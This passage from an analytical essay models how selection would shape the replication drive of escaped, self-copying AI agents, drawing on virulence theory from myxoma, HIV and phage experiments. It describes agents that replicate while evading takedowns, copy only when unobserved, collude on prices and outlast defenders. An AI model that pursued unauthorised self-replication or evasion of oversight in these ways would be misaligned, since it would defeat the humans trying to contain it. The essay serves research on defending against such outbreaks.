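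Contests can also waste most of the compute that goes into them. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents managed job queues on a system with limited capacity and had no way to coordinate. They sent it so many automated requests that in one run it accepted only 117 of 2.4 million. Agents on the same model tend to make the same choices, which makes this congestion more likely. When 30 agents started a project together, 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name. Copies of one lineage would presumably converge on the same hosts and the same ways of earning money, so a stronger drive to replicate, shared by all of them, could use more compute without capturing more.

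The same likeness can help agents cooperate. Anthropic had three to eight agents compete as sellers with identical costs, each trying to maximise its own profit. With a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, they still matched each other's prices through the public listings. Higher prices would help rogue agents of both types, but the benefit would not cancel out of s. In the dollar example, collusion that raised every copy's earnings by 9% would move s from −0.066 to +0.034 per day.

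## Whether there is a best level of replication drive

There was a best share of the compute budget to use for copying, and an agent that exceeded it made fewer copies. Takedowns could also set a best level of drive, even for agents with plenty of compute. If a stronger drive leads to more attempts, extra attempts yield fewer and fewer copies, and every extra attempt adds to the losses from takedowns, then there is an attempt rate at which one more attempt loses as many copies as it gains. A variant with a slightly stronger drive than the resident has a positive s when the resident is below that rate and a negative s when the resident is above it.

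### A worked example

In the running example, copies rose in proportion to attempts. Suppose instead that they level off:

$$r = \frac{0.6\,a}{a+1} - 0.02 - 0.06\,K\,a$$

The curve is invented. A resident with a = 0.5 still makes 0.2 copies per day, but no agent can make more than 0.6, however often it tries. Growth is fastest where the slope of r is zero, which gives

$$(a+1)^2 = \frac{10}{K} \quad\text{and so}\quad a^* = \sqrt{10/K} - 1$$

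The best attempt rate is about 2.2 per day for K = 1 and 0.41 for K = 5. For K = 10 and above it is zero, because even an agent that rarely tries to replicate gains at most 0.6 copies per attempt and loses at least that many.

| Attempts per day (a) | Growth rate with K = 1 | Growth rate with K = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | +0.068 | +0.020 |
| 0.41 | +0.130 | +0.031 |
| 0.5 | +0.150 | +0.030 |
| 0.6 | +0.169 | +0.025 |
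| 1 | +0.220 | −0.020 |
| 2.2 | +0.261 | −0.268 |
| 4 | +0.220 | −0.740 |

With K = 1, the variant at a = 0.6 has an s of +0.019, about half its value when copies rose in proportion to attempts. With K = 5, the resident grows by 0.03 per day, but the variant's s is −0.005. The resident grows because each attempt adds 0.4 copies on average and loses the equivalent of 0.3. An additional attempt would add only about 0.27 and lose the same 0.3. Growth depends on the average return per attempt, while selection depends on the return from an additional one, so when returns diminish, growth by copying no longer guarantees that selection favours more copying.

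Selection is weak near the peak. With K = 1 and a resident at the best rate, a variant that tries 20% more often has an s of about −0.003 per day, so its ratio to the resident would halve in about 220 days. For a variant that tries 20% less often, s is about −0.004 per day and the ratio would halve in about 170 days. A population could therefore stay well away from its best rate for a whole outbreak. Two types with very different drives can also have an s of zero between them. In the table, agents that try once a day and agents that try four times a day both grow at 0.22 when K = 1.

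The peak's location depends on how fast returns fall, which nobody has measured for AI agents. The curve 0.3a/(a + 0.25) also gives the resident 0.2 copies per day, but it puts the best attempt rate at 0.87 for K = 1 and 0.25 for K = 5. Locating the peak therefore requires knowing the yield at several attempt rates, not just the resident's.

### The virulence trade-off

Biologists worked out this argument for diseases. Virulence is the harm a parasite does to its host, which most models count as extra deaths. According to *Theory and Empiricism in Virulence Evolution*, early theories suggested that parasites would evolve to be harmless, since harming the host is a poor strategy in the long run. In the early 1980s Roy Anderson, Robert May and Paul Ewald proposed a trade-off instead. A pathogen can spread poorly because it kills its host too soon or because it isn't contagious enough. *Virulence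 and Pathogen Multiplication* explains that if greater virulence makes a pathogen more contagious, with diminishing returns, selection should favour a low but nonzero level of virulence.

*The adaptive evolution of virulence* derives the trade-off from the standard expression for a parasite's fitness:

$$R_0 = \frac{\beta S}{\mu + \nu + \gamma}$$

R₀, the number of new infections that one infected host causes, equals βS/(μ + ν + γ). The numerator is the rate at which the host infects others, where S is the density of hosts that can catch the disease and β is the rate of transmission to each. The denominator adds the rates at which the host dies of something else (μ), dies of the disease (ν, the virulence) or clears the infection (γ). If β and ν rise together, R₀ can peak at an intermediate virulence.

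In the accounting equation for agents, the copying term corresponds to βS, background removal to μ and losses from copying attempts to ν. But R₀ counts offspring per lifetime, while s compares growth per day. In the worked example with K = 1, an agent leaves the most copies over its lifetime at about 0.58 attempts per day, but growth is fastest at 2.2. Lifetime offspring is the right measure when the population size is steady, so a biological optimum calculated from R₀ would set the attempt rate too low for a population of agents that is still growing.

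### Myxoma in rabbits

The trade-off hypothesis gets much of its standing from the myxoma virus, which causes a mild skin tumour in a South American rabbit and a lethal disease in European rabbits. To control its wild European rabbits, Australia released a strain in 1950 that killed an estimated 99.8% of those it infected. Within two years slightly weaker strains dominated in the field, even though releases of lethal virus continued (*Evolutionary History and Attenuation of Myxoma Virus on Two Continents*). The weaker strains still killed 90 to 99% of infected rabbits, but more slowly, which gave mosquitoes more time to pick up the virus from the rabbits' skin. Very weak strains also fared badly, because the rabbits' immune systems could control them, according to *Myxoma Virus and the Leporipoxviruses*.

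This is good evidence for a peak, but the peak was at high virulence. *Genomic and phenotypic characterization of myxoma virus from Great Britain* puts the death rate from most of the weakened Australian strains at 70 to 95%. The best virulence was therefore intermediate, but much closer to near-certain death than to harmlessness. If replication drive has a best level, agents at that level could likewise be very aggressive.

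Anderson and May (1982) assumed that all strains were equally transmissible, whereas most people now associate the trade-off with more virulent strains being more contagious. *Virulence evolution in response to vaccination* explains that the more virulent strains produced longer infections if the rabbit survived, but rabbits survived less often, so fitness peaked at intermediate virulence. A later analysis also found an intermediate peak, using data in which the more virulent strains were more transmissible, except at very high virulence. The cause therefore can't be inferred from a peak alone. A best attempt rate among agents might come from takedowns, a shortage of compute or the agents' own limited time, and defenders could shift it only if they knew which.

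The level of virulence that spread best also changed over time. *Divergent Evolutionary Pathways of Myxoma Virus in Australia* reports that most field samples from 1950 to 1981 had intermediate virulence. But the rabbits evolved resistance, and by the 1990s most wild rabbits infected with the original strain recovered without trouble. Resistance probably pushed the virus back towards greater virulence, because weak strains do not last long in resistant rabbits. Defenders who change their methods could shift the best attempt rate for agents much faster than rabbits evolved resistance.

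### HIV and the shape of the curve

HIV allows a stricter test because researchers have measured both sides of the trade-off. After the first weeks of infection, the amount of virus in the blood settles at a fairly stable level called the set-point viral load. A higher set point makes a person more infectious but brings on AIDS sooner. HealthDay's *HIV Transmission Highest for Intermediate Viral Loads* reports a 2007 study in which Christophe Fraser and colleagues measured the set point in 123 Dutch men and related it to how long they went without symptoms. For infectiousness, they used published data on heterosexuals in Zambia and Uganda. Transmission over the whole infection was highest at intermediate loads, which were also the most common.

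The most common viral loads match the best ones, which suggests that the virus has adapted, but the transmission rates and durations in that calculation came from very different populations. In *A transmission-virulence evolutionary trade-off explains attenuation of HIV-1 in Uganda*, Blanquart, Grabowski and colleagues took both from one study in the Rakai District. They followed 817 couples in which only one partner had HIV at first. The rate of transmission rose in steps from 0.019 to 0.14 per year as the set-point viral load increased. Among 562 people whose infection had a known starting date, the expected time to AIDS fell from 40 years to 5 as the load increased. Multiplying rate by duration gives about 0.76 new infections at the lowest loads and 0.70 at the highest, so the shorter infections offset the higher transmission rate.

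Fitness peaked at a mean load of about 2,500 copies of the virus per millilitre of blood (95% interval about 400 to 10,000). In the late 1990s the mean for new infections was about 30,000, so the model predicted that selection would lower it. Between 1995 and 2012 the load of newly infected people fell by about 60%, and none of the other explanations that Blanquart and colleagues tested could account for the fall.

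The fall is weaker evidence for the trade-off than it looks. In the model, the trade-off alone lowered the load by about 0.01 per year on a log scale, less than half of the observed 0.022. The rest would have to come from mutations within each patient that weaken the virus on average, and Blanquart and colleagues had little data on how strong that effect was. In terms of Price's equation, selection accounts for one part of the decline and a change between parent and offspring for another. Moreover, set points rose in Europe and North America over roughly three decades. A fitness peak could explain both trends if the western populations started below theirs, but then the direction of change in one place is little evidence for or against the theory.

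Selection could act on the set point only because the virus passes it on. Viral genes accounted for an estimated 36% of the variation in the Ugandan group, with an interval from 6 to 66%. Blanquart, Wymant and colleagues (2017) estimated a third for Europe in *Viral genetic variation accounts for a third of variability in HIV-1*. The rate of change in the model is proportional to that share. If copies of an agent inherited only a third of the variation in attempt rates, their population would approach its best rate a third as fast as with full inheritance.

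Evidence for the trade-off is thin beyond myxoma and HIV. The trade-off appears throughout the theory of virulence, but Blanquart and colleagues describe its empirical support as scarce, citing among others a 2009 review by Samuel Alizon and colleagues. The shape of the curve has been studied even less, though most models assume that transmission levels off as virulence rises. *The virulence–transmission relationship in an obligate killer* points out that an intermediate optimum requires this levelling off. If transmission instead rises ever faster, the best virulence is the maximum. The evidence is weaker still for agents, because no experiment has varied their attempt rate and counted the copies.

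### Whether extra attempts yield less

Returns on extra replication attempts are likely to diminish, because an agent has limited time, probably attacks the easiest targets first, and can run out of compute or money. But these limits create a best level of drive only if returns diminish for the agent that makes the extra attempts, because it exhausts its own network, money or time. If every agent draws on one pool of vulnerable machines, an eager agent uses up targets that the others would have found, so the yield falls for everybody. The eager agent's share of the remaining targets still rises with its attempts, much as the eager copy gained while its neighbours lost when ten copies shared a GPU, so selection for drive continues.

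Returns might even rise at first. If an agent learns from its attempts and writes down what worked, one that tries often will be more likely to succeed on each attempt than one that tries once a month. The notes that raised a small model's success rate at starting inference are weak evidence for this, although that test compared generations, not attempt rates.

Losses might level off too. The worked example assumes that the tenth attempt is as risky as the first, but defenders who look only for the presence of copying software could catch an agent that copies once a week almost as easily as one that copies every hour. Suppose that attempts cause losses of 0.3a/(a + 0.1) per day instead of 0.06Ka, so that most of the risk comes with the first few attempts. Then growth is −0.02 for agents that never try, −0.12 at one attempt every ten days, +0.01 at one per day and +0.14 at three per day. Growth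 is lowest at about 0.16 attempts per day, so selection pushes the rate towards zero if the resident starts below that level and upwards without limit if it starts above. Two outbreaks with the same defenders could therefore evolve in opposite directions because they began at different rates.

### Agents that copy only when it is safe

Unlike a virus, a planning agent can decide to wait, so the strength of its drive to replicate may have little to do with how often it tries. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, discuss a version of this problem for AI systems that humans select, in which a system that understands the selection criteria could hide the traits that would count against it. An escaped agent that understood how defenders find it could similarly copy itself only when nobody was likely to notice.

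Suppose an agent gets one chance a day to copy itself. Half the chances are safe, and the other half carry a 12% risk of a takedown, so the average risk is 6%, as in the running example. Attempts succeed 40% of the time in both cases, and each takedown removes ten copies.

| Type | Attempts per day | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| Never copies | 0 | −0.02 |
| Takes every chance | 1 | −0.22 |
| Takes only safe chances | 0.5 | +0.18 |

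An agent that can't tell safe chances to copy from risky ones does best by never copying, while one that can tell them apart does best by taking every safe chance and no others. A second planning agent with twice the desire for copies would also accept all the safe chances and refuse the risky ones, because it wants copies and a risky attempt loses 0.8 of them on average. The two planning agents have the same growth rate, so s is zero even though their drives differ by a factor of two.

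This objection is a strong reason not to infer an agent's drive from its attempt rate, but it assumes that the agent has good judgement. If the agent mistakes a share ε of good chances for bad ones, and the same share of bad chances for good ones, copying has a net benefit only when ε is below a third. In METR's test of telling effective from ineffective ways around monitoring, Anthropic's best internal models did little better than chance, which would put ε near a half. That was a different task, and models are improving quickly, so the result is weak evidence about agents a year from now. But it suggests that early escapees would lack the judgement the objection assumes.

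If agents judge imperfectly which chances to replicate are safe, there is again a best level of drive, in the form of a confidence threshold. An eager agent takes chances it is less sure about, while a cautious one passes up some that were safe. Selection would then tune how confident an agent must be before it tries to replicate. Because agents would inherit this threshold rather than a fixed attempt rate, they would make more attempts when defenders relax and fewer when defenders search, and the same threshold could produce ten attempts in one week and none in the next.

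### Copying as a means

An agent may copy itself without a special drive to do so. Nick Bostrom, Steve Omohundro and others have argued that self-preservation and acquiring resources help with almost any goal, so capable AI systems would tend to pursue both. This is usually called instrumental convergence. Copies serve both purposes, since they survive the loss of the original and can do more work. If every agent in a population already copies itself whenever that helps, wanting copies for their own sake as well changes little. With K = 1, a resident that had worked out the best rate would make 2.2 attempts per day, and a variant whose extra desire for copies raised this to 2.6 would have an s of about −0.003.

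The argument holds only if more copies always advance an agent's goals. An agent that wants to finish a particular job may need only three copies. If the resident stops at three and replaces the ones it loses, its long-run growth rate is zero, while a variant that keeps copying at the running example's pace grows at 0.15 per day. Then s is +0.15, and a special drive to copy accounts for nearly all of the difference in growth. So s is near zero among agents with open-ended ambitions and large among agents with modest ones, and which kind would escape is an open question.

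In Pan's experiments, the 11 models that copied themselves after a prompt about survival did so as a means to an end. The other 21 may have lacked the skill rather than the inclination.

Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, goes further and denies that today's AI systems have drives of their own. In his view, their goals are narrow and depend on context, unlike the fixed drives of evolved creatures, which are tied to an urge to survive. A language model does nothing until someone prompts it. He thinks it would take millions of rounds of selection to produce anything like an instinct for self-preservation. This description fits a chatbot better than an agent that people leave running for days on a task, and a standing instruction can have the same effect as a drive.

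If Boudry is right, though, selection for replication drive would be stronger after an escape than if he is wrong. The resident would make almost no attempts, and trying more often helps most when starting from almost none. With K = 5 in the worked example, a variant that makes an attempt every two days has an s of +0.05 against a resident that never tries, and with K = 1 it has +0.17. Boudry argues that such a variant would be rare at first, since somebody would have to write the instruction or a copy would have to change its own. That rarity could delay the start of selection, but it would not change its strength.

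### Skill that lowers exposure

In biology, the trade-off is a constraint on which combinations of traits can evolve. *Theory and Empiricism in Virulence Evolution* notes that if each part of fitness could evolve independently, a virus would become more contagious, longer-lasting and less deadly all at once. Most models rule this out by assuming that some of the parts change together. That assumption is sometimes wrong even for viruses. In Uganda, HIV subtype A was more transmissible than subtype D at every set-point viral load, so its advantage does not depend on having a better set point. Blanquart and colleagues predict that it will slowly replace D.

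Agents have more ways to raise their curve. In the worked example, the best attempt rate is the square root of 0.6/(qK), minus one. With K = 5, halving exposure per attempt (q) from 0.06 to 0.03 raises the best rate from 0.41 to 1. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, the Hungarian institute of one of the biologists who warn about evolving AI, points out that such systems could also pass on what they learn and improve themselves by design, without waiting for random mutations.

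This changes the order in which traits would spread. Take the evasive variant described earlier, whose precautions reduce its copies by a quarter but lower its exposure to 0.02 per attempt. With K = 5 and diminishing returns, it grows at 0.08 per day and the resident at 0.03. Its s is +0.05, while a variant that only made more attempts would have an s of −0.005. Once the evasive type is common, the best attempt rate is about 1.1 per day, and a variant with a = 0.6 now has an s of +0.009 against it. Heavy takedowns would select first for evasion and then, among the evaders, for more copying. A defender who saw attempt rates fall in the first phase could easily mistake the drop for success.

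Some of the constraint on viruses also applies to rogue AI agents, since smaller models send less traffic but fail more often. Nobody has measured how much of it applies.

### Whether selection favours selfish AI

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) makes the broadest claim about how evolution would affect AI. He argues that competition between companies and between countries will make natural selection a dominant force in AI development, and that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. In his example, rival firms give their AI agents different limits. An agent told never to break the law has fewer options than one told not to get caught, so the second will generally do better, and other firms will copy it. Hendrycks expects the most successful agents to deceive people, seek power and resist being switched off. He also argues that what makes animals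 cooperate, such as kinship and the return of favours, would not protect humans from AI.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws on Hendrycks's paper, uses "selfish" for any trait that expands the influence of AIs at the expense of humans. An AI that helps people build more capable but less understandable AIs is selfish in this sense, whatever it wants. In Hendrycks's story, customers and companies also do most of the copying, by adopting agents that perform well. His argument therefore gives little direct support to the idea that a drive to replicate would spread. Applied to escaped agents, his comparison of legal limits favours the type that copies only when it is safe, which made half as many attempts as the reckless type.

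Boudry and Friederich answer that Hendrycks shifts between two meanings of natural selection. He shows that AI development meets the biologist Richard Lewontin's minimal conditions of variation, differences in reproduction, and heredity. But dog breeding meets them too, and breeders have often selected for meekness and obedience. Owners kill aggressive dogs or keep them from breeding, so aggression lowers a dog's fitness. Selection tends to favour selfishness when it is blind, meaning that nobody chooses the parents. As long as people decide which AI systems to build and release, Boudry and Friederich see no general reason to expect selfish ones, though they accept that a breeder can also want a vicious dog.

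They make an exception for AI that "goes feral", as domestic animals do when they escape and choose their own mates. They agree that AI systems could be a grave danger if they copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing time and money. A rogue population would do both, so the two sides disagree less about the direction of selection after an escape than their papers' titles suggest.

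Boudry and Friederich add that feral AI need not evolve blindly, because agents with foresight might plan their own evolution, deciding which features to keep and which to drop. Planning changes which variants appear, and may make them appear much faster, but selection still acts on them. If one lineage decides to limit its copying and another doesn't, the second gains share whenever extra copying is an advantage. Restraint could last only if the restrained lineage could stop the others or if every lineage agreed to it.

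The dispute over how close we are to a feral population has continued in 2026. The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a warning about "evolvable AI" in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Boudry's Quillette essay *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) describes their distinction between breeder scenarios, in which humans control reproduction, and ecosystem scenarios, in which nobody does. They hold that freely downloadable models already look more like an ecosystem, because many users copy and modify them for their own purposes. Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that these users are still breeders, however many there are, just as countless farmers shaped medieval crops without a central plan. He notes that in the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of coding agents that rewrite themselves, scores on tests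 chosen by humans largely determine which agents have offspring.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, cite experiments by Pan's group and Palisade Research as evidence that models can already copy themselves, which would allow a move to the ecosystem scenario. The experiments are fair evidence of that ability, but not that selection has begun to favour anything. Müller et al. themselves say that the self-replication seen so far is not a consequence of evolution. They also argue that humans can test an increasingly complex system only by its behaviour, so even careful breeders might miss a rare, catastrophic trait.

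Boudry accepts their main warning that, after an escape, imperfect control would select most strongly for the ability to get around it. He expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and the people who fight them, in which neither side wins for good. The comparison supports his view that defenders can keep up, but computer viruses depend on human authors for most of their improvements, and a lineage of capable agents might not.

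The sign of s would also depend on how a feral population began. A reader commenting on Boudry's essay points out that feral dogs, unlike wolves, keep many of the traits that people bred into them. Escaped agents would likewise start with the traits their training gave them. Developers train their models against unauthorised copying, so most escapees would probably begin below their best attempt rate, where s for a more eager variant is positive. The exception is a population whose copies are so closely linked that one takedown removes ten or more. In the worked example, the best attempt rate for such a population is zero, so a trained reluctance to copy would be an advantage.

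## How the coefficient changes during an outbreak

Suitable machines run short during an outbreak, because each machine an agent takes is no longer available to the others. The best attempt rates worked out so far do not account for this shortage. As it develops, a variant that was gaining on the resident while most machines were free can start to lose ground, even though neither type has changed.

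### Growth rate and copies per lifetime

Let h be the share of hosts that are free. Suppose that agents pick their targets at random and fail whenever the target already runs a copy. If a type makes b copies per agent per day when every host is free, and loses d copies per agent per day, it grows at

$$r = b\,h - d$$

For agents, R₀ (the basic reproduction number) is the number of copies an agent leaves over its lifetime when every host is free. An agent with a removal rate of d lasts 1/d days on average, so R₀ = b/d.

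The resident from the running example makes 0.20 copies per day and loses 0.05, so its R₀ is 4. The variant attempts to copy itself every day instead of every two days. It also takes fewer precautions, so each attempt carries a 10% chance of a takedown instead of 6%. It makes 0.40 copies per day and loses 0.12, so its R₀ is 3.3.

| Share of hosts free (h) | Resident's r | Variant's r | s per day |
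|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | +0.15 | +0.28 | +0.13 |
| 60% | +0.07 | +0.12 | +0.05 |
| 35% | +0.02 | +0.02 | 0 |
| 30% | +0.01 | 0 | −0.01 |
| 25% | 0 | −0.02 | −0.02 |

The selection coefficient is s = 0.20h − 0.07, where h is the fraction of hosts that are free. As hosts fill up, the variant makes fewer extra copies but its extra losses stay the same, so s falls, reaching zero when 35% of hosts are free.

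A type's numbers hold steady when the share of free hosts is 1/R₀, which is 25% for the resident and 30% for the variant. The resident can therefore keep spreading after the share falls below 30%, when the variant can no longer replace its losses. Selection favours the type with the higher growth rate while free hosts are plentiful, and the type with the higher R₀ when few remain.

The variant can still become very common in between. In a population of one million hosts that starts with 1,000 resident agents and 10 variant agents, the variant's share of all copies rises from 1% to 49% by day 40 and peaks at about 53% around day 50, when agents occupy 650,000 hosts. It then falls to 38% by day 100 and 11% by day 200. Someone who measured s at +0.13 in the first week and assumed it would stay constant would expect the variant to make up more than 99.9% of copies by day 100.

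A higher attempt rate alone would not have reversed the sign. If the variant's attempts were as safe as the resident's, it would lose only 0.08 copies per day, its R₀ would be 5, and s would still be +0.02 with a quarter of hosts free. Each attempt yields a net gain when the resident's numbers are steady, as it does in a growing population. Crowding therefore reverses the sign only if the type that attempts more often loses more copies per attempt or gains fewer.

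With diminishing returns, the best attempt rate falls as free hosts run out. In the worked example with K = 1, if the yield of attempts is proportional to the share of free hosts, $h$, the best rate is $\sqrt{10h} - 1$. It drops from 2.2 per day when all hosts are free to 0.58 when a quarter are. An agent also leaves the most copies over its lifetime at 0.58 attempts per day.

### The theory from infectious disease

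Richard Lenski and Robert May predicted in 1994 that virulence would rise at the start of an epidemic and fall later, as uninfected hosts became scarce. Day and Proulx (2004), in *A General Theory for the Evolutionary Dynamics of Virulence*, derived the same result from an equation for the average virulence of a parasite population. In its simplest form, the equation is

$$\frac{d\bar\nu}{dt} = V\left(S\,\frac{d\beta}{d\nu} - 1\right)$$

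where ν, β and S are the virulence, transmission rate and density of uninfected hosts from the formula for R₀, and V is the variance in virulence among infected hosts. The cost of one more unit of virulence is one more unit of deaths, so it is always 1. The benefit is the extra transmission multiplied by the number of hosts still available. In the agent example, 0.07 extra losses per day bring 0.20 extra copies, or 2.9 copies per unit of loss, and multiplying this by h gives 1 when 35% of hosts are free.

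Most earlier theory looked for the virulence that maximises R₀, an approach that assumes the epidemic settles down before each new strain appears. Day and Proulx reach the same long-run answer when evolution is very slow, but their equation also describes how virulence changes along the way. Day and Gandon (2005) argue that following evolution over time can give a very different account of what drives it than R₀-based theory does.

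The size of the early rise depends on V. If strains differ little, the epidemic uses up its hosts before average virulence rises much. A rogue population descended from a single escape might also vary little, and so fill the available hosts before selection for replication propensity had much effect.

The early advantage of eagerness can also persist after most hosts are occupied. In disease, a second strain may infect a host and displace the first, so in Day and Proulx's model infected hosts add to the benefit of virulence, as uninfected ones do. An agent might similarly take over a machine that already runs another agent. Suppose that an attempt on an occupied host works a fraction k as often as one on a free host, whichever type occupies it. With a quarter of hosts free, s for the variant becomes −0.02 + 0.15k. This is positive once k exceeds about 0.13, so a modest ability to displace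 other agents would be enough to keep the variant gaining.

### The experiment with phage λ

*Evolution of Virulence in Emerging Epidemics* (Berngruber, Froissart and colleagues, 2013) tested the prediction with phage λ, a virus that infects the bacterium *E. coli*. The virus can insert its genome into the bacterium's and lie dormant, so that both daughter cells inherit it when the cell divides, or it can burst the cell and release particles that infect other cells. The ordinary strain mostly lies dormant. A mutant called λcI857, with a single mutation in the protein that controls which of these happens, mostly bursts its hosts. In separate tests at 35°C, the ordinary strain was about six times as likely as the mutant to insert its genome.

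The experiment used eight chemostats, vessels that receive fresh nutrients and lose old culture at a steady rate. Each began with equal numbers of cells carrying the two strains. In four, about 1% of the bacteria carried the virus at the start, and in the other four nearly all did. The researchers labelled the strains with fluorescent proteins of different colours, swapped the colours in half the vessels to control for effects of the labels, and took samples every hour.

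In the vessels where 1% of the bacteria carried the virus at the start, it reached nearly all of them after roughly ten hours. The mutant gained on the ordinary strain for the first seven hours and then declined. In the vessels where nearly all the bacteria carried the virus at the start, the mutant declined from the beginning. In a second experiment, with six larger vessels that started at 1%, 10% and 99%, the mutant's peak was lower when more of the bacteria carried the virus at the start.

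The agent example has the same property. Its s always equals the resident's growth rate minus 0.02, so the ratio of variants to residents can never grow by a larger factor than the resident does. A resident that starts on 0.1% of hosts can multiply 750-fold before it stops growing. One that starts on 10% can multiply only 7.5-fold, so a variant that starts at 1% of copies can reach at most 7% by then.

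The result is good evidence for the theory because the model predicted the reversal without being fitted to the competition data. The researchers set its values from separate measurements of the two strains and from published work. The match was only qualitative. Benhamou, Blanquart and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of virulence in emerging epidemics*, fitted a model to the data from the first experiment and derived how s behaves at each stage. Once nearly all the bacteria carry the virus, s is the rate at which dormant copies of the ordinary strain become active again minus the rate for the mutant. In the simulated data used to check their method, these rates were 0.007 and 0.02 per hour, so s was −0.013 per hour. Almost no cells are left to infect at that stage, and bursting a cell destroys a host that would have passed the virus on.

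The comparison with agents is weaker on this last point, because a dormant phage multiplies when its host divides, while an agent that makes no attempts can only persist. In the experiment, virulence was a disadvantage mainly because a phage that killed its host lost the copies it would have gained from the host dividing. Berngruber and colleagues expect the same rise and fall whenever greater transmission has some other disadvantage, such as a shorter infection, and the variant in the agent example has one. An infected cell is also immune to a second phage of the same kind, so the mutant could not take over occupied hosts as an aggressive agent might.

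The vessels were well mixed and had no defenders. In the second experiment, virus-resistant bacteria spread in five of the six vessels after 40 hours, long after the reversal. This resembles a slow patching campaign.

Phage λ can also adjust its behaviour to the state of the epidemic. Virus particles are more likely to lie dormant when many of them enter the same cell, which usually happens when few uninfected cells remain. An agent that could estimate the share of free hosts could do something similar. If it behaved like the variant while more than 35% of hosts were free and like the resident after that, its s against the resident would start at +0.13, fall to zero and stay there.

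### Cleaning, patching and targeted removal

Defenders change s directly when they remove one type faster than the other, and indirectly when they alter the number of free hosts. The table compares several responses in the agent example at a moment when 60% of hosts are free and the variant makes up 10% of copies. Patching repairs the weakness that lets agents in, so a patched machine is no longer a host.

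| Response | Resident's r | Variant's r | s per day | Growth of all copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.07 | +0.12 | +0.05 | +0.075 |
| Remove an extra 0.10 per day of both types | −0.03 | +0.02 | +0.05 | −0.025 |
| Patch half of the free hosts | +0.01 | 0 | −0.01 | +0.009 |
| Remove an extra 0.10 per day of the most visible type (the variant) | +0.07 | +0.02 | −0.05 | +0.065 |
| Remove an extra 0.10 per day of the most common type (the resident) | −0.03 | +0.12 | +0.15 | −0.015 |

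Removing both types at the same rate reduces total numbers the most but does not change s. Targeting the visible variant reverses s but barely slows the population, because nine in ten copies are residents. Targeting also favours agents that hide, as in Lo and Zhao's model of display and escape. Patching reduces both types' copying by the same proportion, which changes s because the variant copies more.

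These are the effects on the first day. Later effects can differ because removal frees hosts. Suppose the resident has filled the network until only a quarter of hosts are free, and the variant's s is −0.02 at that level. Defenders then start cleaning an extra 5% of copies per day off their machines, without patching the machines. At first s stays at −0.02, but the resident declines until half of the hosts are free, and s rises to +0.03. The share of occupied hosts has then fallen from 75% to 50%, but it rises again to 57.5% if the variant replaces the resident. Cleaning without patching can therefore select for a stronger drive to replicate, even when defenders treat every copy the same.

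Patching free hosts has the opposite pattern over time. If defenders patch half of the remaining free hosts in the same full network, s drops from −0.02 to −0.045. Both types then shrink until free hosts again make up a quarter of the original number of hosts, and s returns to −0.02 with fewer agents than before. If defenders patch more than three quarters of all hosts, neither type can maintain its population.

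Day and Proulx found a similar contrast for diseases. If hosts clear infections faster, uninfected hosts immediately become more common and selection favours greater virulence. If all hosts die faster, uninfected hosts become less common at first and selection favours lower virulence. But infected hosts die faster too, so in the long run fewer remain to infect new hosts, uninfected hosts become more common and virulence rises. Calculations based on R₀ treat the two changes as identical. For agents, the second case resembles owners replacing old machines with new ones that have the same weakness.

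A rule that targets the most common type makes s depend on the variant's share. In the table, s is +0.15 while the variant is in the minority and −0.05 once it is in the majority, so neither type can take over. Defenders might instead remove each type at an extra rate proportional to its share, for example because they write detection rules for whatever they see most often. If that extra rate is 0.10 per day times the type's share, s falls to zero when the variant makes up 75% of copies. Measuring s while the variant was rare would correctly show that it was spreading, but it would be a mistake to infer that the variant would replace the resident.

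Out-of-date information would make the two types alternate as the majority. If defenders act on counts that are 14 days old, they keep removing residents for two weeks after the variant becomes the majority. With free hosts held at 60%, the variant reaches 89% of copies before defenders switch to removing it. Its share then takes 42 days to fall back to half, and the delay lets it fall to 33% before defenders switch back to removing residents. The sign of s would change repeatedly without any change in the agents.

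### Late responses

How long defenders take to respond affects how common each type is when the response begins. If an outbreak starts with 990 resident agents, 10 variant agents and plenty of free hosts, there are about 5,200 residents and 220 variants after 11 days, which is how long OpenAI took to detect its agents after they reached the internet in July. After 30 days there are about 89,000 residents and 44,000 variants.

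If defenders now remove an extra 0.20 of both types per day, s stays at +0.13. The resident shrinks at 0.05 per day, but the variant still grows at 0.08. After the 11-day delay, the total falls for three weeks, from about 5,400 copies to 3,000, then rises again because the variant has become common enough for its growth to outweigh the resident's decline. After the 30-day delay, the total falls for less than two days before rising.

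The variant would grow throughout the early response, but the falling total would look like containment. When the total began to rise, defenders could easily mistake the variant's continued growth for agents adapting to the removals. An extra removal rate above 0.28 per day would shrink both types whenever it began, but a late start would leave far more copies to remove.

### New escapes and changing rules

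Removing agents faster than they copy themselves may still not end an outbreak if new agents keep escaping. *Evolutionary AI Control* (Cadotte, 2026), a single-author preprint, studies populations in which some copies are authorised and others break a limit on reproduction. Its evidence is mathematical proofs and examples, not observations of agents. In one example, a growing authorised population occasionally produces an unauthorised copy. Each unauthorised copy leaves fewer than one successor on average, so every unauthorised lineage dies out, but the expected number of unauthorised copies grows without limit because the growing authorised population keeps starting new lineages.

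For example, suppose there are 1,000 authorised agents and their number grows by 10% per generation. Each generation, one in a thousand of them produces an unauthorised copy, and each unauthorised copy leaves half a successor on average. After 50 generations there are about 117,000 authorised agents and 200 unauthorised ones. The unauthorised population has grown about as fast as the authorised one, but without new arrivals it would halve each generation.

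This kind of persistence doesn't show that selection favours copying. An unauthorised lineage in this example contains two copies on average, counting the first, so selection has little time to act. The mix of types mostly reflects which agents keep escaping. If 5% of escapees had a strong drive to replicate, their share of the unauthorised population would stay close to 5% unless that drive made their lineages last much longer. Preventing escapes would then change the population more than removing agents that have already escaped.

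Cadotte also gives an example in which two sets of rules each eliminate a population but alternating between them makes it grow. There are two classes of agent, A and B, which could correspond to two kinds of machine. Under one set of rules, each agent in class B leaves two successors in class A, and agents in class A leave none. The other set does the reverse. If either set stays in force, the population is gone within two generations. If the rules switch every generation, the agents are always in the class that can reproduce, and their number doubles each time.

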